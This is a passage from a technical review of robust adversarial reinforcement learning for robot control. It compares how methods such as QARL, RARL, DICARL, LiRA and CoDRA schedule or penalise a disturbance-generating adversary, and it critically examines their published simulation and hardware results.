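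### A sparse reward and a disturbance that stops learning

QARL's schedule helps most clearly on a Cartpole task where the protagonist must swing the pole up and earns a reward only when the pole is nearly upright. Early in training, the protagonist rarely gets the pole there even without an adversary, and if the adversary's pushes prevent it altogether, every attempt earns zero.

| Method | Against a fresh adversary | Undisturbed |
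|---|---|---|
| QARL | 203 | 255 |
| Plain SAC | 188 | 186 |
| Force Curriculum | 67 | 1 |
| RARL | 47 | 49 |
| MixedNE-LD | 11 | 13 |
| Timetable | 2 | 3 |

RARL's protagonists do badly on this task even when nothing disturbs them, so they failed to learn it. The task accounts for nearly all of RARL's average loss in the best-response test, which falls from 5.6 per cent over all 15 tasks to 0.6 per cent without this one.

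The timetable fails here too, despite 40 iterations without any disturbance. The final returns don't show whether those iterations were too few to learn the swing-up, or whether the protagonists learned it and then lost it as the force grew.

Force Curriculum's failure is harder to explain. If the protagonists had never reached the floor of 10, the cap should have stayed near zero and training should have resembled plain SAC, which reaches 188. They may have learned the task and then lost that ability faster than the schedule could lower the cap.

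### How hard the final test was

In 12 of the 15 tasks, plain SAC's return against a fresh adversary is at least 98 per cent of its undisturbed return. Either the caps were mild for a fully trained protagonist or the fresh adversaries had not learned to use them. Most of the losses in the performance column therefore come from protagonists that learned the task badly rather than from successful attacks on good ones. On the Quadruped running task, for example, the timetable's protagonists earned 110 under attack but only 158 undisturbed, compared with 371 undisturbed for plain SAC.

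The exception is a Cartpole task in which the protagonist must keep the pole balanced and again earns a reward only near the upright position. This was the only task where the attack was devastating, and no schedule gave much protection. The adversary cut plain SAC's return from 498 to 33, RARL's from 477 to 38 and QARL's from 495 to 48. QARL's return under attack was 45 per cent higher than plain SAC's, but its protagonists still lost nine-tenths of their return.

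Some of the reported returns are also hard to reconcile. On the Hopper standing task, plain SAC earns 248 against a trained adversary but 8 without one. An adversary can always apply no disturbance, so a competent one could not make the return about 30 times higher than it is without an adversary. Reddi and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Returns on this task are similarly tiny in the transfer test, which also has no adversary. QARL earns 12 and plain SAC earns 4. That 8-point difference counts as a 200 per cent improvement and accounts for about 13 of the 48.7 percentage points in QARL's headline average robustness gain. Without this task, QARL's average gain is about 37 per cent, still far above RARL's 6 per cent.

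### What the comparison shows about raising the force

RARL and Force Curriculum give the fairest comparison for judging a force schedule, because both use learned adversaries that push at the same points with the same final force cap. Force Curriculum, which adds the schedule, did worse on average in both tests. In the best-response test, RARL did better on nine tasks and Force Curriculum on five. Under changed mass or friction, each did better on seven. Force Curriculum did better on several running and walking tasks, but its return was far lower on Ball in Cup (39 compared with RARL's 441) and Acrobot (8 compared with 33).

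The collapse on Ball in Cup may have come from the way the test was run. Force Curriculum's protagonists earned 476 there against a trained adversary but 63 undisturbed. Their network takes the current force cap as an input, and it was trained with caps near zero only at the start, before it had learned much. If the tests without an adversary set that input to zero, they put the network in a condition it had hardly been trained on since. Reddi and colleagues do not state which value they used, so the result is weak evidence against raising a force cap in response to performance.

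The timetable's result is even harder to interpret, because its adversary differs from RARL's in more than its schedule. The timetable's protagonists were trained against altered motor commands, but the paper does not specify whether the fresh adversaries in the best-response test altered motor commands or pushed on the body. If they pushed on the body, these protagonists met an unfamiliar kind of disturbance; otherwise, the test differed from the one given to RARL and QARL. The same problem applies to MixedNE-LD, whose adversary has an action share of 0.1.

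QARL's advantage over RARL also has more than one possible source. Its protagonists receive the temperature as an input, train against several temperatures in every iteration, and face large random pushes early in training. The study has no baseline in which the adversary pushes at random throughout, which matters because random forces alone can be a good form of robust training. In Lee and Lee's double-pendulum experiment, for instance, training with random forces gave lower costs than RARL under weak pushes.

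### Replacing the rule but keeping the temperature

To isolate the benefit of responding to performance, Reddi and colleagues ran a separate experiment that kept QARL's adversary and changed only the rule for lowering its temperature. They compared the full method with a linear decrease, a version that adjusts a single temperature instead of a distribution, and a version that draws only one temperature per iteration. The table gives average returns under changed mass and friction.

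| Temperature rule | Hopper, hopping | Cheetah, running |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 28 | 260 |
| Linear decrease | 19 | 233 |
| Single adjusted temperature | 22 | 218 |
| One draw per iteration | 13 | 241 |

Plain SAC scored 23 and 230 on these tasks in the main comparison, so the linear schedule gave almost no benefit. Drawing several temperatures per iteration also appears to matter, perhaps because the protagonist keeps training against adversaries of different skill.

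Results also vary between experiments. QARL scored 43 on Hopper and 276 on Cheetah in the main comparison, but the full method scored 28 and 260 in this table. The difference of 15 on Hopper is larger than the gap of 9 between the full method and the linear decrease. Compared with plain SAC's 23 on Hopper, QARL's gain is 87 per cent in the main comparison and 22 per cent in this table. The margins of error in the published summary, at most 1.2 percentage points, do not reflect variation this large.

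In QARL, SAC also adjusts the protagonist's temperature separately from the adversary's, so that the protagonist isn't forced to act at random while it is learning. When Reddi and colleagues gave both policies the adversary's temperature, the return on Cheetah fell from 276 to 243, about the same as RARL's 245.

### How fast the adversary may improve

Reddi and colleagues also varied the step limit $\epsilon$ on three tasks. The returns are again averages under changed masses and friction, and the last row repeats plain SAC's results from the main comparison.

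| Step limit $\epsilon$ | Cartpole, sparse swing-up | Walker, running | Hopper, hopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 158 | 207 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 142 | 221 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 184 | 284 | 28 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 228 | 16 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 220 | 14 |
| Plain SAC | 121 | 239 | 23 |

A limit of 0.5 worked best on all three tasks, and Reddi and colleagues used it everywhere. At every other limit, QARL did worse than plain SAC on Walker and Hopper. They explain that a low limit leaves the adversary too random at the end of training, while a high limit makes the adversary's behaviour change faster than the protagonist can adapt.

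The collapse on Cartpole is surprisingly sharp. The first update can lower the mean temperature to 0.043 with a limit of 0.5, to 0.042 with 0.7, and to 0.041 with 1.0. These differences accumulate over later updates, but they still seem small for a drop in return from 184 to zero.

The explanation for low limits is also incomplete. With a limit of 0.1, about 30 full steps would reach the target. Reddi and colleagues run ten evaluation episodes per iteration and need 30 episodes for each update, so 200 iterations would allow about 66 updates. The return floor, or noise in the estimated return, must therefore have blocked many updates.

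The floor needs tuning too. On Cheetah, floors of 20 and 30 gave returns of 265 and 267, and the floor of 40 used in the main comparison gave 276. Floors of 5 and 100 gave 234 and 233, hardly better than plain SAC's 230. The adversary improves regardless of how the protagonist is doing if the floor is very low, and hardly improves at all if it is very high. The earlier version of the paper by Reddi and colleagues lists the Cheetah floor as 10, while the conference version lists 40.

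QARL replaces the timetable's turning points with a return floor for each robot and a shared step limit. A floor is easier to choose in one respect, because a designer can run plain SAC first to see what return to expect. But Reddi and colleagues tuned these settings for their own method and gave Force Curriculum the same floors, so some of QARL's advantage over Force Curriculum may come from that tuning.

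### Wind in a maze

In another test, a four-legged robot had to walk to a goal through a zone where the adversary could blow wind from right to left. RARL converged to a poor policy, while QARL's robot learned a gait that anchors one leg to the ground and moves forward with the others.

Reddi and colleagues then multiplied the training wind by factors from 0 to 4 and measured how often each robot reached the goal. At four times the training wind, QARL's robot could still succeed, Force Curriculum's sometimes could, and the other methods' robots could not. This is the study's most direct evidence that a protagonist trained with a gradual schedule can withstand disturbances well above its training cap. The anchored gait may be the reason, since a foot planted against a wind of 600 may also hold against a stronger one. But the result comes from a single task, in which the wind always blows across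 the same zone in the same direction.

The schedule may have worked differently here than in the other tasks. The robot earns at most 5 points per step, for standing upright at the goal, so a 500-step episode can earn at most 2,500, and the floor of 2,000 is 80 per cent of that. An upright robot would reach the floor if it averaged about 1.1 distance units from the goal over the episode. If the listed settings are correct, QARL's adversary could become less random only when the protagonist was already close to the best possible result. The good performance in strong wind would then be due more to the demanding floor, and perhaps to continued random wind, than to a fully purposeful adversary.

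### Later comparisons

*Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the temperature schedule to a four-legged robot that must avoid a moving obstacle controlled by the adversary. During training, the scheduled version, Hi-QARL, succeeded more often than RARL, each against its own adversary. The comparison gives Hi-QARL an advantage because its adversary was deliberately more random for much of training.

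A different group used QARL as a baseline in two later studies. *UACER* reran SAC, RARL, MixedNE-LD, the timetable and QARL with five seeds, using Reddi and colleagues' published code, but did not include Force Curriculum. Because the implementation is shared, agreement between the studies would not rule out errors in the code.

*UACER* builds on QARL, keeps its temperature schedule, and reports better results than QARL alone. It changes how the policies estimate future return. Several networks estimate it in parallel, and the method combines their estimates, allowing optimistic values early in training and favoring more conservative ones later. Some of the instability that remains under QARL's schedule therefore seems to come from poor estimates of return, which a different budget would not necessarily fix.

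The group's 2026 study, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, identifies one such error. SAC keeps two estimates of each action's value and uses the lower one to avoid overestimating it. Under adversarial disturbances the two estimates can differ widely, and always using the lower one then makes the protagonist systematically too pessimistic. The study's method penalizes large differences between the estimates. So an adversary can make a protagonist too cautious through the learning algorithm as well as through the size of its budget.

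Neither of these studies tests whether adjusting the strength by a rule works better than varying it at random. Schott and colleagues made that comparison for disturbances to a robot's observations. Their rule, which adjusts the strength to what each state can tolerate, gave better results than a fixed strength or one drawn uniformly at random from a range. For forces on a robot's body, nobody has published a comparison between QARL's schedule and random pushes under the same cap.

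## Making the adversary pay for disturbance

The schedules that Reddi and colleagues compared control how quickly the adversary reaches full strength. After that, it can push as hard as its cap allows without penalty. Penalizing disturbance gives it a reason to hold back, but the designer must then choose the penalty's weight. In a linear system, the Riccati equation gives the smallest weight for which the game has a solution. No such equation exists for neural policies, so several groups have built methods that adjust the adversary's incentives during training.

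### A penalty on instability that both policies pay

Zhai and colleagues base their method, DICARL, on dissipation, the principle that a stable system loses energy unless something outside supplies it. A ball rolling in a bowl climbs less high with every swing, and climbs higher only if someone pushes it. Control engineers describe this stored energy with a Lyapunov function $F$, which assigns each state a number that is low when the system is calm. DICARL asks that, on average over the states visited,

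$$F(s_{t+1})-F(s_t)\le\tfrac12\big(g^2\|w_t\|-\|r_t\|\big),$$

where $g$ limits how strongly the system may amplify a disturbance (they write it $\lambda$). Stored energy may rise only if the push was large enough to account for the rise. Added up over a run, the inequality keeps the total size of the signal $r$ below $g^2$ times the total disturbance, apart from a constant that depends on the starting state.

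A neural network learns $F$ during training. The amount by which a step breaks the inequality is

$$D=F(s_{t+1})-F(s_t)+\tfrac12\big(\|r_t\|-g^2\|w_t\|\big),$$

and both policies lose $m$ times this amount from their training objectives, where $m$ is a fixed weight. The protagonist maximises its usual objective minus $mD$, so it gets an extra push towards actions that calm the system. The adversary still tries to lower the return, but it also loses $mD$, which discourages changes that make the system unstable. The game is therefore no longer zero-sum, because both sides gain from stability.

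Suppose $g^2=4$, $m=0.1$ and the reward signal has size 1. For a push of size 1, the allowed rise in $F$ is 1.5. If $F$ rises by 2.5, $D$ is 1 and each policy loses 0.1. If a push of size 2 causes the same rise, the allowed rise is 3.5, so $D$ is −1 and each policy gains 0.1. DICARL thus penalises damage that is out of proportion to the push, rather than the push itself, as an ordinary disturbance penalty does.

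This causes a problem in the adversary's update, where Zhai and colleagues take the next state and the reward from recorded runs and recompute only the disturbance. If the update is taken literally, the only part of $D$ that the adversary can change is $-\tfrac12 g^2\|w_t\|$, so it reduces its penalty by making the disturbance larger, which is the opposite of the intended restraint. The penalty may therefore work mainly through the protagonist.

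The stability theorem behind the method also fits some tasks poorly. In control theory, $r$ is an error signal that should shrink to zero, but a running robot should keep earning reward. Without disturbance, the inequality would require $F$ to fall by half the reward at every step, which can't continue forever because the theorem requires $F$ to be at least zero. The network also learns to match an estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected, and this estimate is often negative, which the theorem doesn't allow for $F$. For tasks like running, the penalty is therefore a rule of thumb that needs experimental support.

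### DICARL's results in simulation and in flight

The main experiment used the same 100 combinations of altered masses and the same scoring as the force-cap comparison. The table adds the methods that comparison left out.

| Task | RARL | Noisy action share | Random masses | DICARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 72.8 | 71.2 | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| Double pendulum | 40.6 | 26.9 | 33.3 | 44.1 |
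| HalfCheetah | 82.5 | 46.8 | 84.3 | 87.3 |
| Hopper | 20.4 | 12.9 | 22.0 | 38.4 |

DICARL handled more combinations than RARL on all four tasks, by 18 on Hopper and by 3 to 5 on the others. On three of the four, it also beat protagonists trained on random masses from the test range. The gain was smallest on the double pendulum, the system that loses stability most easily. If DICARL worked mainly by preventing instability during training, the gain should be largest there, at least when the cap is high enough for RARL to perform poorly. In the cap sweep, DICARL did keep working on both pendulums at caps where RARL failed.

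Zhai and colleagues also trained a controller to turn commanded rotation rates into motor signals for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. In simulation, with 10 per cent random noise on the motor signals, the DICARL controller overshot its commands less in pitch and roll than controllers trained ordinarily or with a noisy action share, and it used smaller control signals. All three controllers oscillated strongly in yaw, the rotation about the vertical axis.

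They then installed the network on a real quadrotor without further training. The drone flew smoothly over racing gates with no load, with 63.3 g and with 98.68 g. They also compared its errors with those of a PID controller, a standard hand-tuned controller that makes corrections based on the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

| Controller | Pitch error | Roll error | Yaw error |
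|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.360 | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| DICARL | 0.221 | 0.116 | 0.072 |

DICARL's error was 39 per cent lower in pitch and 63 per cent lower in roll, but 40 per cent higher in yaw. DICARL's commands were mostly faster than the other controller's. The flights show that the trained network works on real hardware with extra weight. They provide little evidence about the penalty's effect, because they did not include RARL or a network trained without an adversary.

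### LiRA and a limit on lost accuracy

*LiRA*, by Taisuke Kobayashi, adjusts the adversary according to how much harm it is doing. The method is model-based, meaning the robot learns a model that predicts the next state and reward, then chooses actions by simulating many sequences with it. Unusually, the adversary is trained to make the robot's predictions wrong, and it lowers the return only as a consequence.

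The method trains one predictive model that sees the disturbance and one that does not. Writing $p(s',r\mid s,a,w)$ and $p(s',r\mid s,a)$ for the probabilities they assign to what actually happened, the models minimise and the adversary maximises

$$-\kappa\ln p(s',r\mid s,a)-(1-\kappa)\ln p(s',r\mid s,a,w)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\nu\,\|\,\nu_0).$$

Here $\kappa$ is the weight that LiRA tunes (Kobayashi writes it $\lambda$, but it is not a penalty coefficient on disturbance), and $\nu_0$ is ordinary mild noise. The adversary learns only from the last two terms. At $\kappa=1$ the middle term vanishes, and the last term, which has a small weight $\beta$, pulls the adversary back to $\nu_0$. At $\kappa=0$ the adversary attacks at full strength, restrained only by the last term.

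What decides the value of $\kappa$ is a tolerance $\rho$ on the gap between the two models:

$$\ln p(s',r\mid s,a,w)-\ln p(s',r\mid s,a)\le\rho.$$

The gap measures how much accuracy the robot loses by not knowing the disturbance. Kobayashi set its limit at $\rho=1.5$, so the informed model can assign the actual outcome at most about 4.5 times the likelihood that the uninformed one does. If the gap is 2.5, the adversary is too disruptive and $\kappa$ rises, whereas at a gap of 0.5, $\kappa$ falls and the adversary gets stronger.

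This tolerance limits lost predictive accuracy, not lost return. Schott and colleagues' rule preserves a fraction of the return, which makes the trade-off easier to interpret. With their fraction at 0.6, a policy should switch to a safer action only if it gains roughly 1.5 points of worst-case return for each point of nominal return it gives up. Kobayashi would like to tie $\rho$ to control performance in a similar way, but for now a designer has to search for a value. He found $\rho = 1.5$ by trying values on one simulated task, between the gap with no disturbance and the gap with a full-strength adversary.

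### LiRA against no adversary and a full-strength one

The simulated robot is a 1-metre-long worm whose task is to move forwards as fast as possible. The protagonist controls four joints near the head, and the adversary controls two, three or four joints in the tail. Each tail joint has at most half the torque of a head joint. Kobayashi compared LiRA with training under mild noise alone and with training against a full-strength adversary, using 12 training runs for each. The tests applied the mild noise and two stronger, slowly varying disturbances.

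The published score adds up shortfalls, so values closer to zero are better:

| Joints under the adversary | Mild noise only | Full-strength adversary | LiRA | Average $\kappa$ in LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1,044 | −994 | −689 | 0.47 |
| 3 | −768 | −759 | −553 | 0.63 |
| 4 | −556 | −394 | −360 | 0.69 |

Protagonists trained with mild noise did well under mild noise but lost much of their speed under strong disturbances. Those trained against the full-strength adversary were over-conservative, with speeds that hardly varied with the disturbance but were always low. LiRA's protagonists were between the two on both counts and had the best combined score on every task. The margins of error are wide, however. With four tail joints, LiRA scored −360 ± 117 and the full-strength adversary −394 ± 197, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

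The score favours over-cautious policies. It subtracts both a method's shortfall relative to the best undisturbed result of any method and its losses under disturbance relative to its own best result. If the best result of any method is 600, a policy that earns 600, 500 and 300 under the three disturbances would score −400. A policy that earns 300 every time would score −300, even though it never earns more than the first. LiRA's lead over the full-strength adversary is therefore probably larger in practice than the table suggests.

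The weight $\kappa$ responded to the adversary's power as intended. With the same tolerance on every task, it settled at a higher value when the adversary had more joints, which kept the adversary weaker. $\kappa$ also followed a schedule that had not been programmed. In every run it first fell towards zero, because an untrained adversary did little harm to the predictions, then rose for much of training and finally fell again as the models improved.

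Removing the tolerance but keeping the pull towards mild noise gave the worst result of all the versions Kobayashi tried on the three-joint task. The fixed pull, with a weight of only 0.001, was evidently too weak to restrain the adversary, but he didn't test whether a larger weight would have done as well as the adjustable $\kappa$.

Kobayashi then trained a four-legged robot entirely in the real world. Its leg controller received virtual sideways forces of up to 150 newtons, about the robot's own weight. He did not train it with a full-strength adversary, which could topple it; an excessive disturbance had done so during earlier debugging and damaged its frame. LiRA kept the forces close to mild noise for the first 40 minutes of training data and increased them over the next 40. By the end, the robot held its position under weak forces, stepped along with strong ones, and kept its balance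 when a person pulled it in four directions. Its return under the strong test force rose from 682 at 40 minutes to 703 at 80.

When Kobayashi continued training to 120 minutes, the disturbances grew more aggressive and the robot lost its balance more often. The weight $\kappa$ should have risen and weakened the adversary, but it rose too slowly. He suspects that by then the stored data was mostly ordinary walking, so the few failures hardly affected the average that drives $\kappa$. A rule that reacts to average harm can therefore respond late to rare falls, which are the most damaging events on a real robot.

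*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022), a predecessor of LiRA in simulation, also adapts how tightly it restrains the adversary, so that the protagonist trains in progressively harder environments. According to Kobayashi, the method needs additional runs with an oracle policy, which would take up scarce time on a real robot.

### A price that follows the protagonist's cost

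A more direct approach keeps the disturbance penalty and lets an algorithm set its weight. Lee and Lee's 2025 quadrotor method adjusts this weight, $\eta^2$, during training. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of the task cost minus the adversary's penalty, and it raises $\eta$ when the estimate is positive and lowers it when the estimate is negative.

Suppose a run has a task cost of 30 and a disturbance energy of 10. With a penalty coefficient of 2, the task cost minus the penalty is 30 − 20 = 10, so the coefficient rises. With a coefficient of 3, the difference is zero and the coefficient does not change. The rule moves the coefficient towards the current ratio of task cost to disturbance energy. A protagonist with a high task cost per unit of disturbance therefore faces a higher coefficient, and so a weaker adversary, until it improves.

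This works as intended only if a cost of zero means perfect control. In the quadrotor task, each step in the air also earns a fixed bonus, and the trained controller's total cost in light wind was about −9. When the total is negative, the rule keeps lowering the penalty on disturbance until the adversary does enough damage to cancel the bonus. Doubling the bonus would therefore make the adversary stronger, even if the drone and the wind stayed the same.

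Lee and Lee tested the method on a simulated small quadrotor that had to follow three paths in random wind. They compared it with four standard learning algorithms trained under random disturbances. On the first path, with wind of up to 5 metres per second, the new method's cost was −9.2 and that of DDPG, the best of the other four, was −7.6. With wind of up to 20 metres per second, the new method's cost was −5.0 and DDPG's was 0.2. DDPG stayed slightly closer to the path in light wind, with an average error of 0.13 metres against the new method's 0.17, but in the strongest wind its error was 0.37 metres against 0.22.

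The four standard algorithms had trained only with disturbances of up to 5, because they learned nothing useful with stronger ones. The new method, by contrast, learned without a hand-set limit on the penalty for disturbance. But the comparison doesn't include the same adversary with a fixed penalty, so the benefit of adjusting the penalty remains unknown.

### Dividing the cost by the disturbance

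In 2026 Lee and Lee removed the adjustable price altogether. Their new method, CoDRA, has the adversary maximise a ratio:

$$R=\frac{J_1}{J_2},\qquad J_1=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big],\qquad J_2=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\|w_t\|^2\Big].$$

$J_1$ is the protagonist's discounted cost and $J_2$ the discounted energy of the disturbance. Taking the logarithm turns the ratio into a difference without changing which disturbances are best, and the gradient with respect to the adversary's parameters becomes

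$$\nabla_\nu\ln R=\frac{\nabla_\nu J_1}{J_1}-\frac{\nabla_\nu J_2}{J_2}.$$

Each fraction is a relative change. If the adversary makes every push 10 per cent harder, the energy $J_2$ grows by 21 per cent, because $1.1^2=1.21$. The harder pushes therefore raise the ratio of cost to energy only if the cost grows by more than 21 per cent. Suppose the cost is 100 and the energy is 50, so the ratio is 2. If the harder pushes raise the cost to 115, the ratio drops to 1.90 and the adversary should push less hard. If they raise it to 130, the ratio becomes 2.15 and the extra force was worthwhile.

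Multiplying the gradient by $J_1$ shows how CoDRA relates to an ordinary price:

$$J_1\nabla_\nu\ln R=\nabla_\nu J_1-\frac{J_1}{J_2}\,\nabla_\nu J_2.$$

This is the adversary's update when disturbance has a penalty weight of $J_1/J_2$. The 2025 method moves its weight gradually towards this ratio, while CoDRA recalculates the ratio at every update.

The protagonist's update contains only $\nabla_\mu J_1/J_1$, so it lowers the task cost as in ordinary training, but with a different step size. This avoids a failure in Zhang and colleagues' linear experiments, where a protagonist weakened its own control because larger states increased the penalty on a frozen adversary. The term $J_2$ also depends on the protagonist, since the adversary reacts to the states the protagonist reaches, but CoDRA's update omits this effect.

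### How the offset changes the incentive

With the plain ratio, the adversary does best by disturbing as little as possible. Even a good protagonist has some cost without disturbance, so as the disturbance shrinks to zero, this cost stays in the numerator while the denominator goes to zero, and the ratio grows without limit. Lee and Lee add an offset of 1 to both averages in the gradient. They describe this as a measure for numerical stability, but it also changes the adversary's objective.

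A simplified version makes the effect visible. Let the cost be $c_0$ without disturbance and grow by $c_1$ per unit of squared force. With the offset, the adversary maximises

$$f(w)=\frac{c_0+1+c_1w^2}{1+w^2}.$$

Its slope with respect to $w^2$ is

$$\frac{c_1-(c_0+1)}{(1+w^2)^2},$$

so $f$ rises with the force only if $c_1$ exceeds $c_0+1$. With $c_0=0.5$, for example, the threshold is 1.5. If $c_1$ is 4, the ratio rises from 1.5 with no push to 3.9 with a push of 5, and if $c_1$ is 1, any push lowers it.

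The threshold depends on how well the protagonist performs without disturbance. If an untrained protagonist has an undisturbed cost of 10, the adversary gains by pushing only if each unit of squared force adds more than 11 to the cost. Once training has reduced the undisturbed cost to 0.1, each unit needs to add only more than 1.1. CoDRA therefore has a built-in schedule that restrains the adversary while the protagonist is still failing on its own.

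In this simplified form, however, the sign of the slope does not depend on $w$, so the adversary should either do nothing or push as hard as it can. The ratio determines only whether it pushes, and the hard cap determines how hard. Moderate pushes become worthwhile when the pole already leans in the direction of the push, because the cost then also includes a term proportional to $w$. With $c_0=1$ and $c_1=0.5$, the simplified adversary does nothing. Adding $w$ to the cost moves the best push to about 0.3, where the cap has no effect.

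CoDRA's offset acts as a trade-off parameter, although Lee and Lee present the method as having none that needs tuning. Replacing the offset of 1 with $\epsilon$ changes the threshold to $1+c_0/\epsilon$. For $c_0=0.5$, an offset of 0.1 raises the threshold to 6 and an offset of 10 lowers it to 1.05. Changing the units of force would also shift the balance, because $w^2$ would change while the 1 in the denominator would not.

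### CoDRA on two pendulums

Lee and Lee tested CoDRA on the single and double pendulum in the same experiments that produced the RARL figures cited earlier, with the same force caps (2.5 and 5) and 20 seeds per method. They trained each method for 100,000 steps, then tested it either under a constant push of 0 to 6 or with changed masses and no push.

On the double pendulum, CoDRA had the lowest average cost at every force. The table compares it with the best of the six other methods at each force.

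| Constant push | CoDRA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

CoDRA's protagonists never fell with pushes of up to 2. At 4 they fell in 8 per cent of episodes, while the learned-adversary, random-mass and undisturbed baselines each fell in at least 54 per cent. Up to a push of 4, the differences in cost are large compared with the variation between seeds. At 6, beyond the training cap, CoDRA fell in 78 per cent of episodes and its cost was only marginally lower than RARL's.

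CoDRA's robustness did not reduce its nominal performance, since its lead was proportionally largest with no push. In that case, ordinary DDPG's cost was about 30 times CoDRA's, so many of the DDPG protagonists had apparently not learned to balance reliably. Much of CoDRA's advantage may therefore come from learning the basic task better.

With changed masses, CoDRA had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations. In the exception, which paired a light lower link with a heavy upper one, CoDRA's cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for the probabilistic action share. Averaged over all nine, CoDRA's cost of 0.89 was not clearly different from the 1.28 for training with random forces.

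On the single pendulum, by contrast, CoDRA had a higher cost than RARL both nominally (1.91 against 0.59) and under a push of 6 (34.1 against 28.5). It did better than RARL in the worst mass combination, at 16.7 against 21.9, but random-mass training reached 11.8. Over-conservatism probably does not explain the higher nominal cost, because the protagonists gained nothing under strong pushes. The standard deviation of the nominal cost was 3.92, twice the average, and the cost cannot be negative, so a few bad seeds must have pulled the average up. With so much variation, the nominal difference between CoDRA and RARL could also be chance.

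Lee and Lee suggest that regulating the adversary helps most where an unregulated one would do the most damage. The results fit that explanation, since a fall ends the episode (with a penalty of 10) only on the double pendulum. But the two tasks also differ in their force caps, damping and episode lengths, and they list the reason for the difference in results as an open question.

### Random forces and the missing worst-case test

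The baseline with random sideways forces tests whether any persistent disturbance is enough. On the double pendulum, CoDRA's cost at a push of 2 was a quarter of the baseline's. On the single pendulum, random forces gave a slightly lower nominal cost than CoDRA, 1.45 against 1.91, but much worse results with changed masses.

The random forces had a standard deviation of 3, which may be far more than CoDRA's adversary used. In a rough calculation for the double pendulum, a steady push of 1 over a full episode of 200 steps has a discounted energy of about 87. If the protagonist's undisturbed cost is 0.08, an adversary that does nothing gets a cost-to-energy ratio of 1.08 with the offset. For the steady push to match that ratio, the cost would have to be about 94, but even a fall adds only 10. The disturbances that give the highest ratio are therefore brief or well below the cap of 5. The adversary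 may not have found them, because training estimates the averages in the ratio from stored data and follows local gradients. The published results do not include the forces it applied.

If those forces were small, the control experiment should have tested weak random pushes. It shows only that strong ones cannot replace CoDRA's adversary. Random forces with the same average energy as CoDRA's disturbances would be a fairer comparison. Running RARL with a cap of 0.5 or 1 would also show whether the ratio has any effect beyond that of a lower cap.

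Lee and Lee trained RARL's two policies in alternating blocks of ten episodes, while CoDRA updates both throughout each episode. This could also explain some of the difference between RARL and CoDRA on the double pendulum. A version of CoDRA with the same updates but without the division would separate the two effects. The baselines also don't include Lee and Lee's own 2025 method or any adversary with a fixed penalty per unit of disturbance.

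These results don't include a best-response test, and Lee and Lee say that a constant push is not a worst case. A protagonist trained against an adversary that is penalized for disturbance may have encountered few large, well-timed pushes. It could withstand a steady push of 4 and still fail against a newly trained adversary that reverses a smaller force whenever the pole swings back. The test would have to use a plain cap on disturbance and the ordinary cost function, because a new adversary trained with CoDRA's objective would also limit its disturbance.

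### What the price adds to the cap

CoDRA still has a hard cap on the disturbance, which Lee and Lee build into the adversary's network by scaling its output to the permitted range. DICARL and *LiRA* keep a cap too. The cap rules out the rare, very large push that a penalty alone would allow. Below the cap, the penalty can keep the adversary from pushing a pole that is already falling, when an extra push does little more harm.

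How much the designer gains depends on whether the penalty or the cap is restraining the adversary. If most of the CoDRA adversary's pushes stay well below the cap, the designer can set a generous cap without searching for the right value. If the adversary pushes at the cap most of the time, the choice of cap matters as much as it does in RARL. Training CoDRA on the double pendulum with caps of 2.5, 5 and 10 would show which is the case. Lee and Lee used only one cap per task, so their experiments can't show whether a penalty makes the cap easier to choose.

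## Taking the budget from what a real robot can meet

A designer who knows which robot will run the controller can base the adversary's budget on that robot. They can weigh the loads it will carry, measure its sensor errors and look up its motors' torque. Studies of legged robots use some of these measurements, although several still choose the main force cap by judgement.

### A 100-newton cap with an automatic price

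In *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* (2024), Long, Yu and colleagues trained a four-legged robot against an adversary that sees the robot's state and can push it in any direction. They capped the force at 100 N to suit the robot's capability, but they don't describe any measurement used to choose that limit.

Within the cap, a price restrains the adversary. The cost $C$ of a step is the amount by which the task reward falls short of its maximum. The adversary maximises $C-\eta I(d)$, where $I(d)$ is the intensity of its push $d$ and $\eta$ the price. The protagonist maximises its usual reward subject to

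$$\mathbb{E}\big[\eta\,I(d_t)-C_t+V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big]>0,$$

where $V$ is the expected future cost from a state. Suppose the push allows a cost of 0.5 and the actual cost is 0.8. The step exceeds its allowance by 0.3. If the robot's reaction also lowers its expected future cost from 3.0 to 2.5, the left-hand side becomes 0.2 and the step passes. The constraint therefore tolerates a brief stumble that leads to recovery. When the protagonist violates it on average, the algorithm gives it more weight in training.

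After each iteration, the algorithm moves $\eta$ a tenth of the way towards the latest ratio of total cost to total intensity. Lee and Lee's quadrotor method adjusts its penalty towards a similar ratio. Because $\eta$ follows the protagonist's results, the constraint compares the protagonist with its recent performance rather than a fixed standard of robustness.

Long and colleagues compared the full method with three others: the learned adversary without the constraint, random forces with the constraint, and random forces alone. They raised the maximum random force steadily from 0 to 100 N because training collapsed when random forces of up to 100 N were used from the beginning. The usual range in such work is 0 to 30 N.

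Without the constraint, the protagonist trained against the learned adversary failed immediately on slopes, stairs and uneven blocks under random test forces of up to 100 N. The full method matched random-force training on slopes and did better on the other two terrains. It also followed its commanded speed more closely under half-second pushes of 150 N, which exceeded the training cap.

In a best-response test, newly trained adversaries toppled the other three protagonists with their first attacks, while the full method's protagonist withstood many. But each new adversary trained for only 500 epochs, compared with 5,000 for the protagonists. The test also kept the original training procedure, which penalized the adversary for the force it used, so an adversary limited only by a cap might have done more damage.

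The researchers also trained a robot to walk on its hind legs, with a cap of 50 N. Under pushes of 100 to 150 N lasting 0.2 seconds, it fell less often than a robot trained with random forces. They used one cap per task, so the experiments show that 100 N and 50 N can work with this penalty, but not whether 50 N or 150 N would have worked as well for the four-legged walker.

### Limits from sensor errors and on the rate of change

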